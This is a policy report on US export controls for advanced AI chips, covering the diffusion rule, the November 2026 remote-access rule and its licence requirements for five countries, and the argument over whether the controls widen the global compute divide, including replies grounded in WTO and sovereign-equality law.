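# US export controls on AI chips and global inequality in computing power: the development critique and the replies

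## What the United States controls, and how unevenly compute is spread

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that run systems such as ChatGPT, because officials fear that rival states, above all China, will use them for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. American companies design most of these chips, so US rules also affect what other countries can buy. The United States, China and a few other rich countries already hold most of the computing power ("compute") that AI needs, and critics concerned with development argue that the restrictions widen this gap by making it harder for poorer countries to catch up. Defenders reply that the rules cover only the most powerful chips, that anyone can rent compute over a network, and that looser rules would let AI capability spread to rivals. Much of the dispute depends on facts about which chips, countries and buyers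 the rules cover, and which of the rules ever took effect.

### Chips and how the rules measure them

AI chips are specialized for multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and they run thousands of these operations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). Analysts often express an amount of compute as the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply it.

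Developers need compute both to train AI models and to run them. In training, thousands of closely connected chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per request, but the total compute grows with the number of users. A developer in Nairobi can train a model on chips in Virginia with little disadvantage, but a voice assistant feels slow when its server is an ocean away. Older chips that would take too long to train a model can still run many models well enough.

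The US rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP) to determine which chips to control. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles). The server version of the H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip that handles short numbers quickly from looking more powerful than it is.

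The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 all lie well above it, as the Compute Law Blog points out, and so do the MI300X and MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020, scores 4,992 and only just crosses the line. The V100 of 2017 scores 2,000, and exporters can ship it freely even to China. (A lower category of control catches some chips under 4,800, depending on how much performance the maker packs into a given area of silicon.)

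### What needs a licence

An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send a controlled item to a given destination or user. The seller applies, and officials judge the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits.

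Many chip sales need no licence. Whether one is required can depend on the destination country, the company receiving the chip, or how that company plans to use it. The rules also cover chips that are already outside the United States. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either may need American permission.

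The rules sort countries into lettered groups for the country test. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo. China matters most for chip policy, but the group also includes Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are among the poorest countries. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, and Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Egypt and Pakistan.

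US export controls cover AI chips made abroad, where nearly all of them are produced. Nvidia designs its chips in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a chip can go from Taiwan to a data centre in Jakarta without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on American equipment. Advanced chip plants rely on American tools and design software, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip, including those that non-American companies design. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide.

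In January 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, since the customer receives neither hardware nor code, and it repeated this view in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes this history. Until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not prohibit a data centre in a third country from renting an H100 to a Chinese company that could not buy one.

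### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

The present system began with the controls of 7 October 2022, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later amended. The original controls targeted China and covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and their use in supercomputers. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, two reduced models for the Chinese market designed to fall outside the limits.

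A year later the Commerce Department closed that gap. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a package that took effect on 17 November 2023. It kept the China-wide licence requirement and extended it to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For the first time, some developing countries with no part in the US-China rivalry needed permission to import top-end AI chips. Since then, any company whose headquarters or parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau has also needed a licence, wherever it wants to install the chips.

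On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published what this report calls the 2025 diffusion rule, the rule that features most in the development critique. It sorted every country into one of three tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost without restriction, and China and the other embargoed states could buy almost none. The middle tier held everyone else, more than 120 countries according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a hostile account written for investors. For these countries the rule set national caps on compute, with exemptions for small orders. It also put export controls on the trained parameters of some advanced AI models.

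The three tiers never took effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which exporters had to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter ever had to count a shipment against a national cap. The middle tier therefore did not cut developing countries off from chips, though many critics still write as if it had. The rule may have changed what companies and governments planned in early 2025, but that is a weaker claim and needs its own evidence.

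The US government caused part of the confusion. The administration promised to replace the diffusion rule but left its text in the code of regulations for another year and a half. During that time, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. As late as 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was issuing guidance on the limits of its decision not to enforce the rule. It explained that companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau still needed licences, because that requirement was older than the rule.

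Meanwhile, the policy toward China itself had loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, moved some applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, meets both limits, although its TPP is more than three times the level at which the controls begin. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the change covers only exports from the United States, so a seller who ships from a third country still faces the presumption of denial.

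### The November 2026 rule

The rules now in force date from 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. (A presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official texts.) As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, but comments are open until 19 January 2027 and details may still change.

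The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the diffusion rule and adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to people who aren't allowed to have them. The World Bank classifies Singapore as high-income and the other four as upper-middle-income. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department also warns governments that tolerate evasion to expect consequences, which could include import restrictions or a worse standing in the export-control system.

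The five-country requirement has a large exemption for chips going to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, as long as the shipments are reported. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. Microsoft can therefore bring H100s into its own data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian cloud company in the same city cannot. This part of the rule affects who owns the chips in Brazil more than whether Brazil has any.

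The diffusion rule had replaced the older list of destinations with a single worldwide licence requirement, so when the rule was rescinded, the department had to write the list back in. Morrison Foerster describes the result as a restoration of the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. At the end of 2026, the requirements therefore vary among developing countries. A university in Egypt or the Democratic Republic of the Congo needs a licence to import an H100, while one in Kenya or Nigeria ordinarily does not, because those two countries are in none of the three groups and not among the five.

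The most novel part of the controls applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or across several that operate as a linked whole. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. Few firms in Mogadishu or Kinshasa will ever rent that much, and the rule is aimed at Chinese technology companies that have been renting compute abroad. Officials review applications case by case. Systems that online shops, social media companies and similar businesses use to recommend products or posts are exempt.

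The control still applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its hardware needs a licence then. An operator that already had such a customer on 19 November 2026 has 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. A data centre company in a developing country may therefore have to choose between American chips and its Chinese tenants, even if nobody there has diverted any chips.

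### Where the compute is

The compute divide is the gap between countries in the compute they host, own or can afford to use. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), the best-known attempt to map the divide, covers the first of these, hosting. It examines six hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every "cloud region" (a cluster of connected data centres in one area) on offer in October 2023. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent, and they interviewed ten experts to help interpret the pattern.

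They found 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately from China), of which 101, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. The United States and China had 49 of the 101. The researchers sorted countries by their best chip. Those with A100s or H100s, which are suited to training, form the Compute North. Those with nothing better than the V100, which is more useful for running models, form the Compute South. The rest are the Compute Desert.

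| Group | Countries | Regions with GPUs | Best chip on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 22 | H100 |
| China | 1 | 27 | A100 |
| Rest of the Compute North | 15 | 36 | A100 (H100 in the Netherlands) |
| Compute South | 13 | 16 | V100 |
| Compute Desert | all others | 0 | none |

Income explains much of this, but not all. Switzerland and Taiwan are in the Compute South, while Norway and the United Arab Emirates are in the Desert, though their wealth makes the lack easier to bear. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and low-income countries, but India, which the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income, had A100s. Developing countries other than China hosted just one of the 48 regions with A100s, the Indian one, and none of the nine with H100s. The census found only one region with GPUs in Africa, which was in South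 Africa and had V100s.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in their method. They counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts as much as one with tens of thousands. They left out Google's own AI processors, smaller cloud firms, government supercomputers and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. Hyperscalers keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would supply any. But the experts generally agreed that an American region was likely to hold more chips of a given type than a foreign one. If so, counting chips would make the divide look wider.

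The export controls did not create the divide in computing power, whatever they have done to it since. The census dates from October 2023, the month before the controls extended substantially beyond China. Brazil, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa had only V100s then, even though US rules did not block them from getting A100s or H100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues credit the controls with keeping the H100 out of Chinese clouds, but say they cannot explain the older chips elsewhere.

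The researchers offer two explanations for the early concentration of new chips in the United States. The chips may arrive there first because Nvidia's sales network is strongest there, then spread to other countries over time. Or the concentration may reinforce itself. The first large group of companies training large models was American, so cloud providers put their best hardware in the United States. Developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to those sites at little cost, which gave providers little reason to build similar sites in cities such as Lima. The gap should narrow by itself if the cause is only slow delivery, but it could last for decades, with or without export controls, if concentration reinforces itself.

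The November 2026 rule is indirect evidence on this. In the census, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil were all in the Compute South, with six GPU regions among them and no chip that the rules would have controlled. Three years later, American officials think enough advanced hardware is heading to those four countries to be worth diverting, and Gayed counts them among the world's fastest-growing cloud markets. The old map is clearly out of date for these upper-middle-income countries. The rule gives no sign of similar change in the low-income countries of the Desert, where the few licence requirements come from arms embargoes, not from a boom in data centres.

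## The case that the controls widen the divide

The core of the development critique is that the controls can widen a gap that existed before them. Think tanks, legal scholars and researchers who study the chip industry make this argument, as do governments, more guardedly.

### Who makes the case

Raj Shekhar, who leads work on responsible AI at India's software trade association, made this case against the 2025 diffusion rule in an article for ORF America, a think tank. By Shekhar's count, the rule restricted about 150 countries with nearly three-quarters of the world's people. India was one of them, although it belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Shekhar calls the rule disproportionate and says it disregarded two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions that aim to close the AI and digital divides, though such resolutions are not binding.

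Shekhar does not object to the earlier controls, which mainly targeted China, and would accept extending them to countries that help China evade them, if Washington picks those countries on evidence rather than speculation. The diffusion rule never took effect, so the article cannot show harm from it. But Shekhar's demand for evidence also applies to the rule that replaced it. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the November 2026 rule lists Brazil as a diversion risk without naming a Brazilian company or documenting any diversion there.

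Other critics describe the exclusion more broadly. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop in early 2025, where 18 experts from industry, universities and policy mapped the problems of the semiconductor supply chain. Most came from Germany and the rest of Europe. Participants said that high capital costs and export restrictions exclude the Global South and smaller nations from AI. The researchers add that countries that cannot make or obtain chips become consumers of sealed technologies from richer ones, a pattern they compare to colonial extraction. The workshop is good evidence of what specialists worry about, but it did not measure how much compute any country had lost.

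The moral premise comes from Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*. They draw on John Rawls's theory of justice and on the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members can do and be. They conclude that helping close the AI divide is a duty under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, not charity. They propose four tests for any policy: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether the policy builds capacity where it is lacking.

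These tests are meant for AI policy in general, but critics can apply them to the November 2026 rule. Some of the burden falls on Brazilian and Malaysian firms that have diverted no chips and had no say in the rule. The legal part of the argument is weaker against the United States, which signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

Governments have made similar complaints. In July 2026, four months before the new rule, an Indonesian deputy minister said the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain. The official accused other countries of weaponizing technology chokepoints, the stages of production that a few countries dominate (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*).

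### Cause, widening and the way out

People often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that the controls caused the compute divide, that they widen it, and that they remove a way to escape it.

The timing contradicts the claim that the controls caused the divide, since Lehdonvirta and colleagues found it already in place in October 2023. Okolo and Raji (2026) share the critics' concerns, but in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* they trace the divide to the cost of training models, poor connectivity and a shortage of skills.

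To show that the controls widen the divide, a critic has to estimate how much compute other countries would have had if the controls had never existed. A growing gap proves little, because American companies would have kept building either way. Neither Shekhar nor Arnez-Jordan and colleagues give such an estimate.

The controls may not always have hurt third countries. Chinese companies could no longer import advanced chips after 2022, so they reportedly rented them in Southeast Asia (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion (about US$23 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh 2026). The article also cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Other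 things attracted investors too, but the early controls on China probably brought compute to an upper-middle-income country that had little. The November 2026 rule now threatens the boom that those controls helped to create.

The effect on the divide also depends on whether compute is counted by who owns it or by where it is hosted. Because the new licence requirement largely spares American companies, it could widen the divide in ownership without changing the divide in hosting.

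The claim about a way out is the hardest to dismiss, because it concerns what countries could do next rather than what they have now. A middle-income country might first build data centres for foreign customers, then use the power lines, technicians and suppliers itself. Malaysia's boom, with its many Chinese tenants, could have led to this. Brazil has a data-centre incentive scheme, Redata, and plans a public supercomputer. The November 2026 rule makes parts of both countries' plans depend on American permission.

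For a country such as Kenya, which ordinarily needs no licence, that route is still open. But the list of five can grow, and a country is more likely to draw attention once its data centres succeed. Investors in Nairobi have some reason to consider that risk, but this is far from evidence that they do.

### From a licence to a lost data centre

The claim that the controls widen the divide depends on a series of steps. A licence requirement brings delay and a risk of refusal, which make a data centre more expensive to finance, so investors build elsewhere. Skills, suppliers and research follow the data centres, and the gap keeps growing. There is less evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones.

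A licence requirement always brings some delay and some risk of refusal, but nobody can yet say how much for the five countries. Their requirement was barely two weeks old at the start of December 2026, too new for a useful record of waiting times or refusals. Egypt and Pakistan would make a better test, because exporters have faced licensing there since November 2023. Data on how long those applications took and how many failed would be better evidence than any forecast about Brazil.

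Queiroz cites the example of Brazil's science ministry, which plans to invest about R$1 billion in AI computing, including a supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced chips. Although the rule neither mentions nor suspends the project, it treats public buyers like private ones. Depending on which chips it picks, the ministry could have the money and a supplier and still have to wait for a US government decision.

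Even a small chance that an export licence will be refused can make a loan much more expensive. Suppose a bank needs an average return of 8% and sees a 5% chance that a refusal will cost it all the interest and half the loan. It must then charge about 11% to make up for the possible loss (0.95 × 1.11 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 1.08).

The best evidence that lenders react comes from Malaysia. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. Teoh's article appeared on 13 November, three days before the Commerce Department issued the rule. Banks were expecting new controls by then, but they were also reacting to American and Singaporean investigations into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which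 Megaspeed denies. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed.

One investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". The banker was describing lenders' fear of an investigation, which a company might face with or without a licence requirement. The reporting shows that American enforcement and the expectation of new rules can freeze lending, at least for a few weeks in one country. It is plausible that licences themselves make loans more expensive, but these deals do not show it.

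Approvals may also have slowed before any of this. Mustaffa reports RM123.5 billion of approved data-centre and cloud investment for the first nine months of 2026. If that figure covers the same kinds of project as Teoh's, approvals fell to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter, from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half. A few large projects can swing quarterly totals, but anyone who blames the rule for a weak end to the year will also have to explain the weak third quarter.

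The claim that the controls lead investors to build elsewhere is so far mostly prediction. Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial adviser deVere Group, expects countries that quickly settle their position with the United States to attract most of the next projects. He says the others "could see investors look elsewhere" (Gibson, 2026, *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*), but gives no example of a project that has moved.

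Accounts from people closer to the market differ. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective about Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, but had not fled, and that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. An unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project, said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source said operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. Some of the capacity at risk was therefore speculative and might never have held any chips.

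On 6 December the Malaysian newspaper Utusan reported that the restrictions had not affected investors' commitments to the country, including in data centres (Hashim, 2026, *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitemen pelabur ke Malaysia*). The report came less than three weeks after the rule took effect, and investors can delay a project while remaining committed to it.

The effect also depends on where a data centre moves. Moving one from Johor to Texas widens the gap between rich and developing countries, while moving it to India, which is poorer than Malaysia and not among the five, hurts Malaysia but keeps the compute in a developing country.

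Critics mostly assert that skills, suppliers and research follow data centres. Effoduh and colleagues give a suggestive example: when Google opened an AI research centre in Accra, local universities updated their curricula and a few Ghanaian venture funds considered AI start-ups for the first time. But a research centre employs researchers, so its effects may not carry over to data centres, which mostly house machines. Effoduh and colleagues also cite a 2004 review of foreign investment by the economists Holger Görg and David Greenaway, who found at best mixed evidence that domestic firms benefit when foreign companies set up nearby.

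Skilled developers can also attract hardware. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer as one explanation for the American lead that cloud providers put their best chips in the United States because the developers were already there. If hardware follows skills, losing a data centre harms a country less than the critics fear.

Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the leading AI companies attract more talent and funding, which strengthens their lead. If they are right, a six-month delay in getting chips could set a country back by far more than six months. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not rule out that new chips simply reach other countries late, so this compounding effect is plausible but unproven.

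### How the five countries reacted

The five governments have mostly complied and bargained. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a hub for passing American goods on to China (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore, the only high-income country of the five, defended its reputation and began talks with the United States about "trusted access" for local companies.

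Indonesia began by asking companies how the rule would affect them. On 27 November its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (Antara News, 2026) reported that the United States was ready to set up secure export cooperation on AI with Indonesia. The list of five countries may therefore be an opening position in negotiations, at least for some of them.

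Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day before the US rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The government also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). When the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on a trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve them.

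Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation in parliament on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would refuse any that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as partial acceptance of the new controls. But the condition Anwar described is that chips American companies produce in Malaysia may go only to the United States, which is separate from the licence requirement for chips entering Malaysian data centres. He did not say what Malaysia will do for a local operator who cannot get a licence.

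In Brazil the main complaint is about unequal treatment. The government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz objects that the exemption for American companies may leave their Brazilian competitors facing greater obstacles. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, argues that the rule targets the computing Brazil wants to sell abroad, and gives the example of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and its data centre in the state of Ceará. Part of ByteDance's business may fall outside the rule, which exempts the systems social media companies use to recommend posts.

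The governments' restraint is weak evidence that the rule does little harm. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, and Anwar told parliament that the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. A government in that position has good reason to complain quietly even if the rule harms it.

### Chips and local languages

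Part of the critics' concern is who decides what AI is like. Okolo and Raji argue that companies in richer countries train the leading models on data that underrepresents the rest of the world, and that other countries then have to use those models regardless of their own languages and needs. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues link this to hardware, arguing that regions unable to access or manufacture chips cannot shape the future of AI. On this view, a health ministry that wants an assistant in Yoruba depends on a foreign company deciding to support the language.

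The reply is that adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on local text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment that the model reads). Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of local text would therefore take about 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about 34 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take that chip about 58 years.

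Low-rank adaptation, which Effoduh and colleagues cite, makes fine-tuning cheaper still. The developer leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This mostly saves memory, so the work fits on fewer or smaller chips. Community projects can also run on little money. Effoduh and colleagues point to Masakhane, a collective of African researchers who share datasets and models for African languages, which large companies have little commercial reason to serve.

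For many languages, training text is scarcer than computing power. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, which limits how much local data developers can collect. A billion tokens is a modest amount for a model trained mainly on English, but many languages have far less than that online, and more H100s would not supply the missing text.

The reply answers only part of the critics' point. Fine-tuning works best when the original model has already learned some of the language. The company that trained the model chose which languages to include, and it also decides whether to release the next version openly. A country that can only adapt other people's models can make them much more useful to its citizens, but it still depends on the choices of the few companies that can afford to train them.

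## The objection that one country decides for all

Some critics object to other countries needing US permission to buy chips, whatever the effect on their supply. If the Commerce Department approved every Indonesian order by the next morning, Indonesia would lose no compute. But it would still need a foreign government's permission, under a list it had no part in writing, and it could not appeal if the department began refusing orders. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call such a position domination, and argue that people who have a master are not free, even if the master treats them kindly.

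Shivam Kumar's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, makes the legal version of this objection. Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad in India, objects to who makes the rules and how, but takes no view on whether the controls are good policy and accepts that they may serve legitimate security interests.

### Kumar's argument

The argument has five premises:

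1. A country without powerful chips cannot train competitive AI models or run them at scale, so chips are now part of the foundation of economic development.
2. The United States decides who gets these chips, even when a foreign company makes them, because a company that defies the rules can lose its American suppliers and customers.
3. The United States has used this power to sort every country into a category, without negotiating with the countries it sorts.
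4. International law treats states as sovereign equals and recognizes a right to development.
5. A country that objects to its category has no forum to go to, no right to an explanation and no appeal.

Kumar concludes that the sorting undermines sovereign equality, and that an American executive order can in effect cancel the right to development.

The principle of sovereign equality in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter gives states equal legal standing, so that none has authority over another, but it does not entitle them to equal supplies of anything. One reply to the objection is that a state may decide what it exports, and Kumar agrees that this right comes from sovereignty and has only modest limits. In a 1986 case that included the American embargo on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state with no treaty commitment to trade can stop trading when it sees fit.

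This reply works well for a chip shipped from California, but less well for one that a Taiwanese company makes and sells to a Brazilian company. The United States controls that second chip only because American tools or software helped to produce it. China has complained that these rules force other countries to follow American policy. The most detailed legal study of China's complaint, Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026), leaves open whether controls that reach abroad in this way are legal.

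The right to development gives Kumar less support, so the argument has to rest mainly on sovereign equality. The UN General Assembly declared the right in 1986, as a human right of every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The declaration is not a treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against it. The right is also a poor match for an objection that is meant to hold even if no country loses access to chips. If Indonesia gets all the hardware it wants, its development has hardly suffered, and only its right to take part in development is still at issue.

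### The tiers and the rules now in force

Kumar's main evidence that the United States sorts countries is the 2025 diffusion rule, which put 18 close allies in its top tier and 23 arms-embargoed countries in its bottom tier. A country in the middle tier could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027 before facing further licence requirements. Its government could double that limit by agreeing with Washington to align its export controls with American security standards.

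Kumar, writing in June 2026, often describes the unenforced tiers in the present tense, but also says they were formally rescinded in May 2025. The Commerce Department issued only a press release that month, announcing that it planned to rescind them, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Six months later Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. This weakens Kumar's account of the facts but fits the complaint about procedure, because a press release had lifted limits on most of the world, and the countries concerned had no more formal say in ending those limits than in creating them.

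The rules now in force ordinarily require no licence for most developing countries, so the United States does not ration chips to most of the world's people, though it still has the power to do so. The Commerce Secretary has to consult only other American officials before adding to the list of five, and the November 2026 rule took effect before any foreign government could comment on it.

The objection has become more concrete for the five listed countries. The exemption for American companies and the limits on serving large Chinese tenants affect how companies do business inside another country. This is closer to what sovereign equality protects against than a simple refusal to sell.

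The terms can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the countries affected, so a company in Jakarta that follows every current rule may not know which rules will apply when its data centre opens. Kumar reports that six days after the Commerce Department eased its China policy in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and require Congress to approve individual AI chip licences.

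### What trade law allows

Kumar's claim that there is no forum is too strong. All five countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), limits export restrictions. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give it to like products bound for every other member. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports by means other than duties and taxes, and it names export licences.

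On their face, both articles count against the United States. Buyers in Brazil need a licence for chips that can go to Argentina without one. WTO panels have also held that a licence is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse it. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken Article XI, partly through delays of up to three months in licensing semiconductor exports. A country can challenge a rule as such, without waiting for a refusal or proving a loss. But Jaffe warns that the precedents conflict, and that the United States could argue that Article XI was meant for licences that enforce quotas.

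The larger obstacle is Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but the action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and in other goods meant "directly or indirectly" to supply a military, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long held that a government alone can judge whether its action meets these conditions.

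In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained to the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that American export licences treated eastern Europe worse than other destinations. It warned that if a good's "war potential" was enough to justify a restriction, practically everything would qualify. The members voted 17 to 1 for the United States without deciding whether the licences were discriminatory. AI chips raise the same problem because they have both military and civilian uses.

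The WTO took a different approach seventy years later, after Russia blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel rejected the Russian and American argument that it could not review a security claim. It divided the question between the panel and the government:

| Question | Who decides |
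|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, on the facts |
| What are the country's essential security interests? | The government, in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, by a low standard |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more fully a government must explain its security interests, and it may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the transit bans were plausibly connected to it.

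Later panels ruled against the United States in four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, and in another over labels on goods from Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong case, the panel said an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

No panel has yet applied any of this to AI chips. China began a case in December 2022 and has expanded it three times, but it has not reached that stage. The United States replied that security matters are political and not open to WTO review. Jaffe calls the legality of the controls on China "a close call", and thinks the United States would do better to rely on the clause about military supplies than on the one about emergencies.

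A Brazilian complaint would probably also depend on that clause, because the United States has no emergency in its relations with Brazil. American lawyers could say that chips sold there may end up with the Chinese army, which would make them indirect military supplies. They would need some evidence that this happens, and the rule names no Brazilian company. Brazil could also ask whether the exemption for American companies protects security or just American business. The United States could reasonably answer that it can supervise its own companies more easily than foreign ones, and that might be enough under the low standard of the Russian case.

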